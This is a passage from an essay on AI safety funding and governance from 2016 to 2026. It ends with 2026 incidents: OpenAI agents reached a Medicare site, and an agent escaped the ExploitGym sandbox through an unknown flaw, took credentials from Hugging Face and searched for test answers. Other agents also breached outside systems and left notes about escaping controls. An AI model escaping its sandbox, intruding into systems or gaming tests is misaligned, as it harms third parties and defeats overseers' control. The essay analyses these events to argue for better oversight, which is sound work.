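The disadvantage of private funding was that a few closely connected people made many of the decisions. Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about these connections. Daniel Dewey, who helped write the research priorities and run the FLI competition, was a friend of one of the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's grant. Dario Amodei, later the first-named author of *Concrete Problems*, helped review the proposals as an adviser. Nate Soares, whose institute had submitted two of them, shared a house with Helen Toner, then an analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that had helped create Open Philanthropy. Disclosure allows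 outsiders to look for favouritism but does not remove it. In a field this small, though, a panel with no such ties might have had little expertise.

### Safety funding in 2025 and 2026

Grants have grown much larger. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, nearly six times the total of FLI's first round. The same month, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects.

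Governments now pay for some of this work too. In 2023 the National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The backers of this public programme include companies that build advanced AI, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud-computing business.

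The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger donor. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", but it did not say when it would spend the money or how much would go to safety. Most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its ability to pay depends on the company's success.

Much safety research now takes place inside the leading laboratories, which do not publish comparable budgets for it, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable total or easily check a company's promises. In 2023 OpenAI said it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured for research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received that share.

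Commercial investment has grown even faster than the grants. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. That was more than 350 times the $40 million that Open Philanthropy had offered safety researchers four months earlier.

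## The gaps named in 2016 and what fills them in 2026

Grants could pay researchers but could not give anyone authority over a laboratory or put engineers into a ministry. In 2016 several people identified what governments lacked to deal with advanced AI, and some described the institutions they wanted. Governments have since built some of these. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents, in June and July 2026, tested the new arrangements.

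### Nobody had the whole job

In February 2016, a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Geoff Mulgan of Nesta gave a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in London. In a paper based on the talk, he wrote that working out what needed to be done was "no-one's job". Companies, engineers and the European Parliament were each drafting their own principles, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee could not tell whether they were learning from one another.

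Mulgan proposed the Machine Intelligence Commission, which the MPs later adapted into a weaker, advisory body. According to Nesta, his version would have had some formal powers of investigation and action, and would have been able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. He was thinking about trust as much as danger: fertility treatment had shown how an industry could earn the public's trust, while a lack of trust had held back genetically modified crops and the use of personal health data. Mulgan was writing about algorithms and data in general, not superintelligence, but a commission with the power to inspect could also have examined a laboratory such as DeepMind.

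Britain's nearest equivalent is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to monitor risks. Parliament has passed no law on the most advanced models, so the institute can test them before release only if companies cooperate. In 2025, nine years after Mulgan's talk, Ritchie and colleagues still recommended that Britain create a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office has this role. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised an AI regulator in November 2026, after the first of the two break-ins.

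### Too few people who understood the technology

The National Science and Technology Council advised American agencies to bring in technical experts at a senior level when making rules for products that use AI, and to borrow people from universities through an existing exchange scheme. Government staff who went to universities to teach could recruit students. This was sensible and cheap, but the Council noted elsewhere in its report that industry salaries were rising faster than academic ones, and agencies had to compete with both.

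In Britain, part of the problem was that ministers did not use the expertise they had. In 2014 the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body, had studied several scenarios for a more automated future. The MPs found no sign that the Government had engaged with the study. In July 2016, while their inquiry was under way, the Government announced it would close the commission.

A shortage of experts also affects which problems officials notice. Andrews, a professor at Cardiff Business School, argued in *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness* that a government needs "discursive capacity", the ability to define a problem in its own terms. Large technology companies offer officials speeches, briefings and research for less than it would cost to produce them independently. Andrews used an older term for this, "information subsidy". One of his examples was a private introductory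 seminar on algorithms for the Commons committee, where Facebook gave a presentation. This was not improper, but a company that explains a technology to MPs can influence which risks they ask about.

Andrews thought that fears of machines overruling people might distract from the ways companies and states were already misusing algorithms. His case for more expertise therefore does not depend on long-term risk. He also described how Britain's Government Office for Science had gathered expertise for a 2012 report on computer trading in financial markets. It brought together about 150 experts from more than 20 countries and drew on over 50 reviews of the forces driving change. It could have done something similar for AI in 2016.

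By 2026 some governments had permanent AI specialists. When Australia investigated the break-in at its Medicare website, the prime minister's department worked with the national cyber security coordinator, the signals intelligence agency and two bodies dedicated to AI (the Office of AI and the Australian AI Safety Institute), according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

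### Officials knew what companies chose to tell them

The White House's monitoring plan relied on companies to report their own progress, but the Council also listed ways to follow the field without their help. Officials could repeat expert surveys often enough to see opinions change, or run prediction markets, in which people bet money on forecasts. They could also look for trends in scientific papers and patents. All of these methods have limits. Papers and patents cover only what companies publish, and surveys and markets can only collect the guesses of people who may not know what a laboratory has built, so none of them would reveal what an unreleased model had recently done.

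This gap was still open in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of his government's review and said they included mandatory reporting. But the third recommendation, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit.

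Companies that report breaches promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Without that protection, a company that expected a fine for every breach it reported would have a reason not to look for them. The government has not said how long companies would have to report.

### Regulators supervised products

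American officials in 2016 planned to rely on the agencies that already supervised cars and aircraft. The road safety regulator could recall a dangerous car, and the aviation regulator had set aside six sites around the country for testing drones. But no agency had a general duty to check whether an AI laboratory's computers were isolated from everyone else's.

One witness told the MPs that AI would probably need its own version of the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates air safety in Britain. The Government later took the opposite approach. In a 2022 policy paper quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, ministers said they should regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". This makes sense because the same model can be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital, but it doesn't cover a model that nobody outside the laboratory is using yet.

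The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand technical documents and other information from their developers. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the break-ins of 2026. A Commission official argued, however, that it could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the European market.

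Australia's planned regulator would fill this gap more clearly. Albanese said it would oversee security throughout the development of AI systems as well as their use, and evaluate models independently. But his government does not expect to introduce the bill until 2027.

### Who asked for outside testing and incident reports

Some people asked for outside testing in 2016. Scherer wanted a government agency to run its own tests, and Altman had wanted developers to demonstrate their systems to regulators. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted evidence from AAAI that it was "critical" to be able to test the safety and reliability of AI systems before deployment. AAAI did not say who should do the testing. Stephen Muggleton, another witness, wanted a way to find exactly where a system had gone wrong so that its developers could retrain it.

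The White House came close to proposing incident reports. The National Science and Technology Council observed that airlines share information about accidents and near misses but the car industry had no comparable system. It recommended that the Department of Transportation work with companies to share more safety data.

A short calculation shows why near misses are so useful. There was roughly one death for every 100 million miles that Americans travelled by road. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its self-driving car is at least as safe. If p is the chance of a death per mile, the number of miles n that the car must travel without a death is given by

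(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

If p is one in 100 million, the car has to travel about 300 million miles. If near misses are 100 times as common as deaths and reliably predict them, 3 million miles would provide similar evidence. The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory, where a disastrous escape should be rare but minor ones may be common. The Council applied it only to vehicles, and neither its report nor that of the MPs proposed that laboratories report their near misses.

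Another gap became visible only in hindsight. Neither report addressed what should happen if a model still in testing broke into someone else's computers, perhaps in another country, so neither discussed whom the developer should warn or how quickly.

### A forum for more than weapons

Governments in 2016 had a UN forum for discussing autonomous weapons but nothing similar for AI in general, although Musk and Bostrom had both wanted international oversight. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Ministers did not hold one until 2023, at Bletchley Park, where 27 countries attended according to Ritchie and colleagues. It focused on the safety of the most advanced systems rather than the ethical use of AI, which the Lords had wanted to discuss. China and the United States both signed the resulting declaration, the first major international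 one on AI safety. This was considerable progress, because China had been absent from the G7 talks of 2016. But the declaration did not require companies to warn foreign governments about accidents, as Australia discovered in 2026.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health care gained unauthorised access to the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent read some private files containing general Medicare data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Albanese called the incident minor. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional and that the company had learned of it only in August.

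Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the dates from documents that officials gave to parliament:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had logged it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| Until OpenAI emailed the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| Until the news reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

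OpenAI sent its warning to a low-level public inbox, Head Topics reported. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman about a week earlier, before the government had any formal notice of the breach.

Australia's proposed reporting rule would shorten only the second stage. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days, the prime minister's office would have waited 66 days instead of 92. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, when it had nothing to report. An inspector who checked how well OpenAI monitored its agents might have saved more time than a deadline. The government could also have shortened the last stage on its own by giving companies a proper address for such warnings.

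Speed matters because attackers can use the same weakness while its owner is unaware of it. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said the time between discovering a software vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. At that pace, attackers could exploit a vulnerability before even a three-day deadline had passed.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He said the company had added monitoring that let staff stop training if a model used the internet improperly. The committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*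 (2026). It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

The second break-in became public much faster, because the victim noticed it. On 9 July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit software weaknesses. An agent used a previously unknown flaw to escape the closed test environment and reach the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

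Hugging Face's investigators believe the agent inferred that the company might store answers to the test, and searched for them instead of solving the problem it was given. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. One flaw in Hugging Face's own data-processing software exposed passwords and other credentials, and another let the agent run code on a working server. The only customer content the agent reached was five datasets, whose names suggested a connection with such tests.

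IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had said anything publicly. The public learned of it within days only because the agent had attacked a company able to investigate and willing to publish what it found. Australia, by contrast, heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI.

The announcement also appears to have prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The test environments were misconfigured and connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or pages that required no password. This is the strongest evidence for sharing incident reports, since one company's accident seems to have led another to discover three that it had missed.

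In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped control more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested this claim, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the figures are accurate, anyone who estimated the risk from public reports would have seen at most about a third of the incidents.

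### Who had the power to act

Several authorities responded to the two break-ins. By the end of November 2026, the main actions were:

| Who acted | What they did | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 American states | Told OpenAI to preserve its records | The letter did not require OpenAI to change its tests |
| Alabama's attorney general | Ordered OpenAI to hand over information | The investigation relied on consumer protection law |
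| Members of the US Senate | Sent questions to Altman | Letters cannot impose a penalty |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic | The AI Act may not cover tests before release |
| Australia's government | Ordered a review and planned a regulator | OpenAI had broken no current Australian law |
| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | A court has to decide the case |

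The states acted first. Stan reported on 4 August that they wanted OpenAI to preserve records, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls (*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman to answer 16 questions (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

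In Australia, the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company criminally responsible for not stopping its system from doing harm. Under such laws, prosecutors usually don't have to prove that a particular person intended the crime. That would help in cases involving AI agents, since nobody at OpenAI had told this agent to break into Medicare.

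California is relying on two general legal grounds, public nuisance and unfair competition. It wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count many more violations, but the order would probably matter more than the money.

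The two sides disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). OpenAI blames an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and several agents working together. It adds that all large developers face such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one of them (Inc. Russia, 2026). Anthropic's three cases partly support the last point. But the general danger was already known, since Altman had called for isolated computers in 2015.

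None of the authorities in the table could have intervened while a test was running. California says that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but training continued for two more hours before staff intervened. When events move that quickly, even an inspector with full legal powers would need to be inside the company or to have checked its automatic controls beforehand.

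OpenAI has begun a pilot programme in which four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will examine its unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage work or hide their behaviour. This access is closer to what Scherer wanted than anything that existed in 2016. However, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

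### Would earlier regulation have helped?

One view is that a law passed in 2016 would have addressed the wrong problems. The MPs' main concerns included biased decisions, privacy and systems that could not explain themselves. Two years later the Lords concluded that the real risks and opportunities of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Laws based on these reports would probably have covered self-driving cars and software for sorting job applications. They would have included little about an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, and Parliament might have been slow to correct them. A witness who worked on self-driving cars made a similar point to the MPs, warning against "too much red tape" before anyone knew what the problems were.

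The history of British policy supports much of this argument, but people in 2016 got some things right. Several asked for closed test environments, which failed at OpenAI and Anthropic ten years later. A rule requiring outside checks on these environments would have had little to apply to in 2016, but it would have addressed the right problem.

Governments could, however, have learned to monitor AI without deciding what to forbid. Barnett and Scher (2025) make this distinction for today's governments in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor advanced AI and stop its development if they ever decide to. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and think a halt will be necessary, which many people dispute. But they argue that being able to monitor and evaluate AI would also help against terrorism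 and other threats, so even people who doubt that AI could escape human control have reasons to want it. The White House defended its policies in a similar way in 2016.

Mulgan's commission would have been a modest version of this. It could have questioned laboratories and built up a staff without first settling whether superintelligence was possible. Its investigators might well have started with the wrong subjects, such as robots and game-playing programs, but they could have changed priorities much more easily than Parliament could change a law.

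The distinction between monitoring and regulation has limits, however. A body that can demand answers from companies needs a law specifying which companies must answer and what happens if they refuse. Some companies would have called that regulation, with some justification. A purely voluntary body would have avoided the dispute, but it would have depended on companies' goodwill as much as the White House did.

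Earlier monitoring might not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because OpenAI did not notice it for weeks. Monitoring would most likely have helped by making reporting routine while the incidents were still small. A laboratory that had been reporting minor escapes to a regulator since 2017 would have known which office to contact in September 2026, and the regulator would have had years of near misses to compare with the breach.
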